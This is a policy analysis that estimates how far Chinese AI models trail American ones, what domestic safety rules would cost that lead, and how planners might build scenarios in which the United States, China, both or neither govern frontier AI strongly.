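CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. The pattern of everyone's answers reveals both how able each pupil is and how hard each question was. CAISI treats models as the pupils. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

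p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. To turn scores into months, CAISI compares the dates on which the two countries' best models reached the same level.

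DeepSeek's results implied a gap of only about two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference between its estimate and CAISI's. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics. But it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on a software test that CAISI built and never published, and 32 percent to 71 percent on a set of hacking problems. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because developers can't tune a model to a test they haven't seen, and because CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. The news site The Decoder warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda too.

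Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, which provide a useful check. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both open models it tested were Chinese. The gap was smaller on 70 short tasks than on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

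| Who measured it | Chinese model | American model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, its own choice of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| CAISI, five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
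| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two results for GLM-5.2 in the middle of the table come from a later assessment by CAISI (2026). Z.ai, the Beijing company that developed the model, was the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, according to CAISI's full report.

In July 2026 another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, briefly seemed to have ended the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, in tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building the part of software that users see. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than frontier models. Both results can be right, so a company that builds websites might see no gap where a government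 worried about cyberattacks would still see one.

Some reports measure the gap in scores rather than time. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" when the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. That lead could represent two weeks of progress or half a year, depending on how fast scores were rising.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that even a gap in months depends on how the analyst defines it. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American model's exactly. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in October, and the best American models scored 148 in February and 156 in May. The gap is five months from the May model and eight from the February one. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores puts the gap at a little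 over seven months. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the data, as CAISI does for its trends.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that open models have been four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla for Chinese open models.

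More recent figures are mostly higher:

- Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser until January 2025, estimated about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).
- A reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, used Epoch AI's index to place Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, six months behind. The reply compared it with the first American model to score higher, so the true gap on that index is probably a little longer.
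- Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, put the lead at six to nine months.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported later that month that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The pressures include export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

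A planner could reasonably use a range of four to nine months for late 2026, with six as the central value. This range covers only released models. A developer that keeps its best system for internal research has a longer lead than outsiders can measure, unless its rivals do the same.

### How much of the lead a rule would use

There appears to be no good public estimate of what California's or the EU's frontier safety duties cost a developer. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of compliance at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a "high-risk" system worth about €170,000. But that estimate was meant for products such as recruitment software, and frontier models have very different costs.

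The computing for tests is cheap. AISI paid about $85 for each attempt by one of Anthropic's Opus models to break into its simulated company network, and it ran ten attempts per model. At that price, a hundred tests of ten attempts each would cost less than $100,000. Most of the expense presumably comes from the specialists who design the tests and interpret the results, and from any delay.

Government testers can work quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. If a regulator required a test of that length before each release, the delay would equal about an eighth of a six-month lead. The lead would shrink by less than that if developers continued their research during the wait.

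Rules that slow research are a bigger threat to the lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI development, has estimated the effect of several such rules.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one large training run at least six weeks late | Anthropic, voluntary | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Anthropic, voluntary experiment | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research |
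| Waiting 60 to 90 days before doing so | Proposed law | About 2 months for the same milestone |
| Limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of compute | Proposal | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

The first three estimates are medians from simulations with widely varying results, reported in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes the developer keeps to the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. The fourth is a rough figure from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, and applies to the rapid progress that might follow once AI does most AI research.

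Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, matters less than a two-week waiting period. Its researchers kept working, so they can probably start the run in January with better methods than they had in November. Lifland thinks the simulation underestimates the delay, but only slightly. A waiting period, by contrast, means researchers always work with tools at least two weeks older than the company's best.

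The proposed 60-to-90-day wait would leave most of a six-month lead when AI can do all AI research. Lifland expects the wait to delay a later milestone, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, by 3.5 to 5 months, which is most of the lead. Both estimates assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A real law would probably exempt minor updates and cause less delay.

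### One company's pause and a national rule

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the same six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic could therefore lose its place among them in that time, even if the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only days.

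A national rule has a different effect from one company's pause because it also slows that company's domestic rivals. Suppose the leading American developer is two months ahead of the next one and makes no progress during a pause. If it pauses alone for six weeks, the American frontier moves back by six weeks. If it pauses alone for six months, the frontier moves back by only two months, because the second developer catches up and carries on. If a law stops every American developer for six months, the frontier moves back by the full six months, which could use up the entire American lead over China.

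A company that pauses alone may also lose customers to competitors at home, but a national law removes much of that risk by making them all pause. Anthropic could also end its pause whenever it chose, so outsiders cannot rely on it as they could on a legal duty. The 2-to-3-day estimate is therefore almost useless for predicting what a national limit on training would do.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much a national slowdown could achieve. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that the right choices at home could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States would need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States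 could without losing to China.

Abu Baker makes the smaller claim that the United States could slow down for a month without much risk to its lead, and that this would need agreement only among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Given the measurements above, that is probably right.

### Whether China would slow down too

A twelve-month delay would turn a six-month American lead over China into a six-month deficit only if China continued at full speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced models and algorithms to steal.

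If an American delay of d months slows China by a fraction f of that time, the lead shrinks by d × (1 − f). With a twelve-month delay, the United States stays ahead only under these conditions:

| American lead at the start | China's slowdown must exceed |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 67% of the American delay |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 8 months | 33% |

Nobody seems to have measured f. The Chinese gap has averaged seven months for several years, which could mean that Chinese developers are largely following American ones or that the two countries are progressing independently at the same pace.

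Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. The compute advantage becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of the research. Its size is uncertain. Wang estimates a ratio of about seven, which matches the chip deliveries discussed earlier, while the ownership figures suggest about fourteen.

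The proposed 15 percent limit offers a test of this argument. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. Under the limit, American developers could use 1.35 units for research on new capabilities. Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for this research before any limit. If China used the same share, it would have 0.64 units for the research, and the United States would still have about twice as much.

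But several companies share the American total. If there were four of equal size, each would have about 0.34 units, roughly half as much as a single Chinese project that pooled all of the country's compute. Parrack considers both this possibility and the risk that export controls fail. A compute advantage therefore makes it easier for the United States to slow down, as long as it can keep chips out of China and, if necessary, combine its own developers' efforts.

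### Who adopted the stricter standards

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives some evidence of how far one market's rules spread. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a simple way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. The list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign.

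It is hard to tell how much the code changed what its signatories do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, before the code existed, and the code partly turned their existing practices into a common standard. Companies send their detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders cannot easily compare what a company does for Europe with what it does elsewhere. Safeguards trained into a model are more likely to reach other countries than monitoring or reporting are.

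Chinese developers have adopted some similar practices without signing. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed its public release for about two weeks for further security checks, KrASIA reports. It also limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, much as American developers have done. None of the Chinese rules on severe risks described earlier required this. The company may have been copying its competitors, responding to officials in private or protecting its reputation.

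The safeguards in Z.ai's previous model were still weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software for cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. It resisted some attempts to manipulate it better than other Chinese open models did, though users can remove the safeguards of any open model.

Laws have spread more clearly than company practice, mainly between governments that already had close ties, such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The Californian and South Korean laws both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which first appeared in the 2023 US federal order that President Trump later revoked. A rule can therefore remain in use after the government that introduced it has gone, although a shared threshold is a small part of a law.

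Companies can influence governments too. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators may be an example, since a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and others may have had the idea independently.

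### Withheld products and moved laboratories

Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in Europe, but the best-known cases had little to do with catastrophic risk.

| Product | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Went offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, months after the United States | Data protection |
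| Apple Intelligence | Apple held it back from the EU in 2024 and launched it there in 2025 | Competition |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | The 2024 licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, chiefly over data |

All four cases involved access to customers. European users had to wait, but the companies did not move their research to escape European law, and the American lead over China was unaffected. The cases are evidence that strict rules can keep some products out of a market, but not that safety rules send dangerous development abroad.

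There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its laboratory or its training because of a safety rule. Developers build data centres far from their headquarters, including in the Gulf, but usually for electricity, land, permits and capital. Chinese companies have rented American chips abroad to avoid export controls, which shows that developers can move their computing quickly when they have a strong enough reason.

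The lack of moves so far probably reflects the content of the rules more than companies' willingness to stay. California's law mostly requires disclosure, and a developer that left the state would still want customers there. Stricter rules, such as the outside evaluations that legislators dropped, might have driven a developer away.

### What carbon leakage suggests

Climate policy has produced much more research on this problem. Economists define the carbon leakage rate as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall in emissions at home that caused it. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and other countries emit 14 more as a result, the leakage rate is 14 percent and global emissions still fall by 86 tonnes.

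That is the average in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014), which reviewed 25 studies, mostly economic simulations. Typical estimates ran from 5 to 25 percent. With a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6 percent.

Empirical studies of carbon leakage have had mixed results. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had caused leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8 percent more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without them. The free emission permits Europe gave to the industries most likely to leave may partly explain its result.

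In the earlier example, a law halved the chance of an accident from 1 to 0.5 percent per training run, while runs that moved abroad had a chance of 2 percent. If a share m of the runs moves, the leakage rate for risk is

2m ÷ (0.5 + 0.5m)

At a rate of 14 percent, fewer than 4 percent of runs would have moved. At 25 percent, the top of the typical range for carbon, just under 7 percent would have moved, and the law would still keep three quarters of its benefit.

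The comparison with heavy industry is encouraging for a state that wants to regulate alone, but AI differs in ways that could make leakage much worse. Each tonne of carbon does about the same damage, while a single dangerous model could do more damage than all other models combined. Industrial averages are fairly stable because they cover thousands of factories, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, so if one left, a large share of the risk would leave with it. Unlike a steelworks, a finished model can also be copied to another country in hours.

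Other differences suggest that AI regulation would cause less leakage than carbon regulation. In simulations, part of the carbon leakage occurs because lower demand in strict countries makes fossil fuels cheaper elsewhere. AI chips might also become cheaper elsewhere if the strict country's developers bought fewer of them, but export controls would keep many of the spare chips out of China. If American developers advanced more slowly, Chinese developers would also have less to copy, so risk abroad might even fall. The carbon figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating leakage from ordinary training runs, but a poor one for the most dangerous model.

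### China's experience of regulating alone

China's security assessments, in force since August 2023, are the closest example of a strict rule that only one leading state has. Chinese models have still stayed only four to fourteen months behind American ones, with most 2026 measurements in the lower half of that range.

The rule therefore did not prevent Chinese developers from keeping pace, but it may have slowed them. American chip controls held them back during the same years, and nobody knows how close they would have come without either restriction. The rule also exempts internal research, so Baidu could develop its next model while Ernie Bot's approval was pending.

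Neither leading state has strictly limited frontier training nationwide while the other carried on. The American export order of June 2026 lasted 18 days and affected the use of one company's models. A better test would be a rule that slowed training at all of a country's frontier developers for several months. Evaluators could then use CAISI's method to see whether the gap between the two countries changed by the full length of the delay or by much less. That would give the first real estimate of how much one leading state slows down when the other does.

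## Building scenarios with a separate value for each state

No one has measured how much one leading state slows down when the other does, so a planner has to prepare for more than one possibility. Giving the United States and China separate values lets the planner do this with only four scenarios: both have strong governance, only the United States does, only China does, or neither does. Most of the work is deciding what counts as strong governance.

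### Choosing the states and drawing the line

A state needs its own value if its government could make a frontier developer test, change or withhold a model, including an unreleased one. In late 2026 only the United States and China clearly qualify. The European Union has little power over systems that American developers keep for their own research, so its rules fit better as background in a scenario.

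Two people who read the same laws should reach the same verdict on whether a state is strong. One workable definition has five conditions, all of which must hold on the date of the scenario:

- The law requires frontier developers to assess severe risks and reduce them, not only to publish plans.
- This duty covers models that developers use internally as well as those they release.
- The government's own AI projects have to meet an equivalent standard.
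- A public authority can test a model and order changes.
- The authority has used its powers at least once.

A state that misses any of these conditions is weak, so a good statute cannot make up for missing inspectors. The condition on government projects guards against secret state development. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a scenario named "The Corked Bottle". After a serious accident, the United States and China sign a treaty restricting artificial general intelligence (AGI), then both secretly continue to fund its development.

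Neither leading state is strong by this definition today. If any binding duty on severe risks were enough, California's law would already make the United States strong, and the present would be a case of lone regulation. The group should set the threshold where crossing it would change the plan, and write it down before anyone drafts a story. Otherwise people will tend to move it to suit the story they prefer.

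### Combinations that cannot last

Planners usually combine the four worlds with one or two other factors, such as which country leads, and discard the combinations that make no sense. Specialists call this morphological analysis, and Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used it to build the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios.

Some combinations of values are inconsistent. For example, the United States and China could not have a verified agreement to limit training if either had weak rules, because a government that cannot inspect its own developers cannot guarantee that they will comply.

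Other combinations are possible but probably wouldn't last long. If China were ahead and racing, strict American rules would face great pressure at home, and Washington might relax them or seek a deal within months. Jake Sullivan, a former security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, consider a world where China holds back while the United States builds superintelligence (*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Foreign Affairs, 2026). They expect China would then start racing "overnight". Such a combination can be a turning point in a scenario, but would be a strange end state for one set in 2035.

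A planner should keep the two uneven worlds even though governments often copy each other. Discarding them would assume an answer to the main question, and the American federal government and China moved in opposite directions as recently as 2025. Pavel and colleagues faced a similar problem because they thought their two axes were "not fully independent". They kept every combination and discussed in each story how one axis might affect the other.

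### Signs to watch

Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a method RAND developed for uncertain conditions. The analyst lists what must be true for a scenario to hold, then chooses signposts, events that would show an assumption starting to fail. For the four worlds, the most important assumptions are about each state's rules.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming strong | Congress requires developers to reduce severe risks and lets an agency order changes | Regulators add severe risks to the assessment before launch and extend it to internal use |
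| Staying weak | Congress overrides state laws without replacing them | The framework on severe risks stays voluntary while models become more dangerous |
| Confirmation | An agency blocks a model that fails a safety test | The regulator refuses a launch for a reason other than content |

A bill or a speech should change the planner's estimate only slightly, because many bills fail, and tighter export controls on chips should not change it at all. The clearest sign of a lasting world in which both countries govern AI strongly would be inspectors from each country working in the other's data centres.

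### The four worlds

| World | Main danger | Who could reduce it | Plans that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | Secret projects, or the collapse of an agreement | The two governments, by checking each other | Verified limits on training |
| Only the United States strong | Chinese developers, especially if they take the lead | China directly, the United States through talks and shared safety methods | Regulate at home, then invite China to match |
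| Only China strong | American developers, who are ahead and face weak rules | Congress, federal agencies and American states | Use the long lead to tighten American rules |
| Neither strong | Developers in both countries, under pressure from each other | Companies at first, then either government | Defences that need no regulator, preparation for a deal |

**Both strong.** Several groups have written detailed plans for this world. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and curbing dangerous research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a story in which the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under Plan A, the course it recommends, each country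 would regulate its own companies and the other countries would verify the results.

Under the checks described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would trace existing chips, move them to data centres that both sides can audit, and control where factories send new ones. They would also set a common limit on AI capability and raise it together. The AI Futures Project thinks the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It estimates that a country using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

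In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a secret Chinese project has less than a 10 percent chance of success. A reader objected on the group's blog that China could gain from cheating even if the secret project failed, because the agreement would still slow the United States. This is a fair criticism of looking only at the chance of success. But the agreement would also slow China's legal projects, and by cheating, China would risk losing an enforced tie that it should welcome while it is behind.

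The collapse of an AI agreement may be the greater worry. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. If an AI agreement ended after several years, the two countries in it could resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the countries should therefore agree that, if the deal fails, they will destroy any data centres built after it was made. He still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent.

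Both states could also become strong without any agreement. Each would then have to guess whether the other was enforcing its rules, and a plan that depended on joint inspections would fail.

**Strong governance only in the United States.** Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it, partly on the argument that an American slowdown would slow China too. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of ideas for further research, includes a "domestic-first" version. The United States would regulate strictly enough to make the risk of an AI takeover acceptable, then seek an international deal later if other countries did not follow.

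The difficulty is time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matches levels of political support to the time available for safety work:

- about ten years with strong international cooperation
- one to three years if the US government secures a lead
- two to nine months if only the leading company uses its own lead

The current American lead over China, roughly four to nine months, is closer to what Greenblatt expects from a company acting alone than from a committed government. A domestic slowdown of several years would require either a much longer lead or a slowdown in China too.

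In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh describes a more aggressive plan in which the US government would build a lead of at least a year, partly by sabotaging uncooperative foreign projects, then spend that time on alignment research. Marsh thinks this could provoke a war and would be at least twice as dangerous as an international agreement.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that American safety rules would affect the race too little to matter, and might even help America. This is plausible if the rules only require a few weeks of testing, but the argument is weak if they slow development by several years. A planner writing this scenario therefore needs to specify how long a delay the American rules cause.

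In the scenario where only China has strong AI governance, the leading developers are American and Chinese rules do not bind them. China could publish good safety methods or offer to negotiate, but American authorities would have to impose binding duties on those developers. Other governments could make outside testing a condition of buying American systems. They could also protect hospitals and power grids against failures that American regulators lack the power to prevent.

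Published plans are of little help in building these scenarios. Marsh sorts them by whether there is an international deal, a committed US government, a worried leading company, or none of these, so none of them starts with China regulating alone.

But strict Chinese rules could lengthen the American lead, which should appeal to Washington. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could "more comfortably exercise unilateral restraint" if China were not racing and breakthroughs were hard to copy. A longer lead could create a similar opportunity, though it might not last, because China could relax its rules if it saw American developers getting further ahead.

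The present is closest to the scenario in which neither country has strong AI governance. Developers in both countries can cause a disaster, and each side can cite the other as a reason not to slow down. Marsh describes two versions led by companies. In one, a company that worries about alignment gathers as much compute as it can so that it can slow down later. In the other, the leading company is unconcerned and a handful of employees work on the risks. Marsh thought these were more likely than either plan involving a committed US government.

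Plans for this world cannot rely on regulators. Whatever Congress does, software companies can fix flaws before AI agents find them, and laboratories that make DNA can screen orders. Marsh also recommends two preparations for a deal: a registry of who owns advanced chips and where they are, and equipment that would limit a data centre to running approved models so that nobody could train new ones there.

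The registry would be useful in all four scenarios. It would support inspections if both states were strong and, if only one were, would help either government estimate what the other's developers could do. Steps like this are a good starting point for a planner who cannot tell which scenario will occur.

### Two worlds with the same average

If strong governance scores 1 and weak governance scores 0, the average for the United States and China is 0.5 whichever of them has the strong governance. The right action in one case is often the opposite of the right action in the other.

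The case for tighter rules in the United States depends on the scenario. If only China has strong AI governance, tighter American rules fill the largest gap, and American developers probably have time to spare. If only the United States has strong governance, further rules might use up the rest of its lead and let less regulated Chinese developers reach the front sooner.

Smaller decisions also depend on which country has strong AI governance. An allied government might have enough money for either a laboratory to test Chinese open-weight models or a scheme requiring outside tests of the American systems it buys. If only the United States has strong governance, the laboratory is the better choice, because American law already requires much of what the purchasing scheme would. If only China does, the purchasing scheme is better. Splitting the money equally would work poorly in either case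 if each programme needed most of the budget.

### Adding probabilities

Scenarios do not need probabilities, but rough ones can show which plans deserve the most money. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the probability of strong AI governance in 2030 is 0.3 for the United States and 0.5 for China.

If strong governance in the United States (probability 0.3) and in China (probability 0.5) are independent, the chance that both countries have it is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. But governments may copy each other or react to the same accident. Shared danger could also encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found this after adding catastrophic risks to a mathematical model of the race. If China has strong governance with probability 0.8 whenever the United States does, the chance that both do rises to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the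 probabilities of the other combinations follow by subtraction.

| World | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Only the United States strong | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Only China strong | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Neither strong | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Either uneven world | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The expected average score is 0.4 in both columns, even though the chance of an uneven world falls from 0.50 to 0.32. Under the planner's original estimates, that chance cannot fall below 0.20, because even if the United States were never strong without China, China would be strong alone in 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 of cases.

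Strong governance in one country could also make it less likely in another, since a government might relax its rules if a rival's restraint gave it a chance to get ahead. If China had strong governance with probability only 0.2 whenever the United States did, the chance of an uneven world would rise to 0.68.

To see when the link matters, suppose the allied government also considers training inspectors for an international agreement. Each of its three programmes reduces risk in only one world, by an amount invented for this example.

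| Programme | World where it helps | Reduction in that world | Expected reduction, independent | Expected reduction, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train inspectors | Both strong | 10 points | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Require tests of American systems | Only China strong | 6 points | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Test Chinese open-weight models | Only the United States strong | 6 points | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The link moves the inspectors from second place to first. It doesn't change the gap between the other two programmes, which is 1.2 points before rounding with or without it. This is because China's chance of being strong alone always exceeds America's by 0.2, the difference between the original estimates of 0.5 and 0.3. A planner therefore has to answer the hard question of how closely the governments follow each other only when considering the inspectors.

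The link also affects what a planner should learn about one country from news about another. Suppose China begins testing before launch whether models can help with pathogens, and such testing is three times as likely if China is going to be strong as if it is not. China's probability of being strong rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The American probability stays at 0.30 if the two are independent, but rises to 0.39 if they are linked.

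Experts can estimate the link by judging how likely China is to be strong if the United States is, and how likely if the United States is not, though their answers will be rough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. That range is not directly comparable with the 0.24 above, because two governments could meet the five conditions without inspecting each other.

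### Three published sets of worlds

Sullivan and Feldman build eight scenarios by combining the possible answers to three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China will race for the frontier or concentrate on using AI and copying American advances.

None of the questions is about domestic rules. American regulation appears among the possible responses within a world, which is reasonable in an essay that advises Washington. China's axis measures ambition, which doesn't determine how strictly it regulates. China could race and still impose strict safety tests, or not race and leave its companies alone. A planner in Washington could keep the matrix and add a value for Chinese rules, while one in Ottawa or Canberra would need to add one for American rules as well.

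The essay usefully adds to the four worlds the question of how easily breakthroughs can be copied. The United States can regulate alone for longer if they are hard to copy. If they are easy to copy, Sullivan and Feldman think the greater danger could make a joint agreement on restraint more achievable, although still hard to enforce. They also sensibly advise a government using such a matrix to choose the world it thinks most likely and test each policy there. It should then identify which policies work in several worlds, which it can reverse, and which would do serious damage if its guess was wrong.

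Pavel and colleagues at RAND developed their eight scenarios with the help of 26 interviews. One axis is whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several compete closely. The other is the result: more power for the United States, more for its adversaries, less for both, or a halt to development. The axes cover power and rivalry, and rules appear only in the stories. In one, American and European regulators agree on a common approach, and in another the US government takes direct control of AI development.

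Using the result as an axis also makes the scenarios less suitable for testing rules. A planner who starts from "AGI empowers the United States" has already decided whether American regulation would make the country lose its lead. In the four worlds, the planner starts from the rules and has to argue for what follows from them. RAND's approach works better for its stated purpose of making policymakers think about extreme outcomes.

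*AI 2040* comes closest to varying domestic rules. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the alternatives to an agreement with China as fighting China, using up the American lead on safety, racing, and shutting everything down. American policy differs greatly between these branches. China's rules change mainly when it joins an agreement, so *AI 2040* has no full scenario in which Chinese rules are strict and American rules are weak. The AI Futures Project has said the domestic-first plan is a scenario worth writing, and it would cover the case where only the United States has strong rules.

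*AI 2040* also mixes two kinds of assumption. Its American leaders make wise choices because the story is a recommendation, while its Chinese government is meant to behave realistically. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, objects that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which are included for realism. A forecast that borrows from the story would need to replace the American choices with more likely ones.

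| Work | What it varies | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | AI progress, ease of copying, Chinese ambition | Responses within each world | No separate value |
| Pavel and colleagues | Number of leading actors, who gains power | Details in some stories | Details in some stories |
| AI Futures Project | American strategy, including a deal with China | Differ between branches | Change mainly through a deal |

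### Keeping the number of stories small

Each added state doubles the number of worlds, so a third state is worth adding only if it changes a decision. To check, the planner can write down the best action in each of the four worlds, then ask whether a strong or weak third state would change any of those actions.

Suppose an American developer trains frontier models in the United Arab Emirates in 2032, and an allied government is deciding whom to approach about a dangerous training run. If American AI governance is strong, American rules apply to the developer abroad and the ally should approach Washington. If it is weak, the Emirati government may be the only one able and willing to interrupt the run. Emirati rules therefore matter in two of the four scenarios, and splitting only those two gives six scenarios instead of eight. A 2027 scenario with no frontier training in the Emirates would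 not need the split.

The same approach works for other factors. The length of the American lead matters most when only the United States is strong, so a planner could write short-lead and long-lead versions of that scenario and leave the other scenarios unchanged. With the Emirati split, this makes seven scenarios, which is still few enough for readers to use.

Scenario builders can merge worlds that lead to the same action. A company that buys only American models may not care what China does, and could combine the two worlds where American governance is weak. Together they have a probability of 0.7 in both columns of the earlier table, so the company doesn't need to estimate how closely the two governments follow each other. Its scenario has a single governance value, which describes the United States rather than the world.

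Low probability alone is a bad reason to drop a scenario. Pavel and colleagues deliberately included unlikely futures with extreme consequences. In the linked case, the probability that only the United States is strong is 0.06. If being unprepared for that world added 40 points of risk, the expected loss would be 2.4 points. If being unprepared for a world with a probability of 0.44 added three points of risk, the expected loss would be smaller, about 1.3 points.

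Two values per state are usually enough to begin with. A middle value is justified if a decision depends on it. For example, a foreign security agency might rely on the incident reports that California requires. Under the strict definition, the United States is weak with or without those reports, so the agency would need a middle value to write a scenario in which the reports stop.
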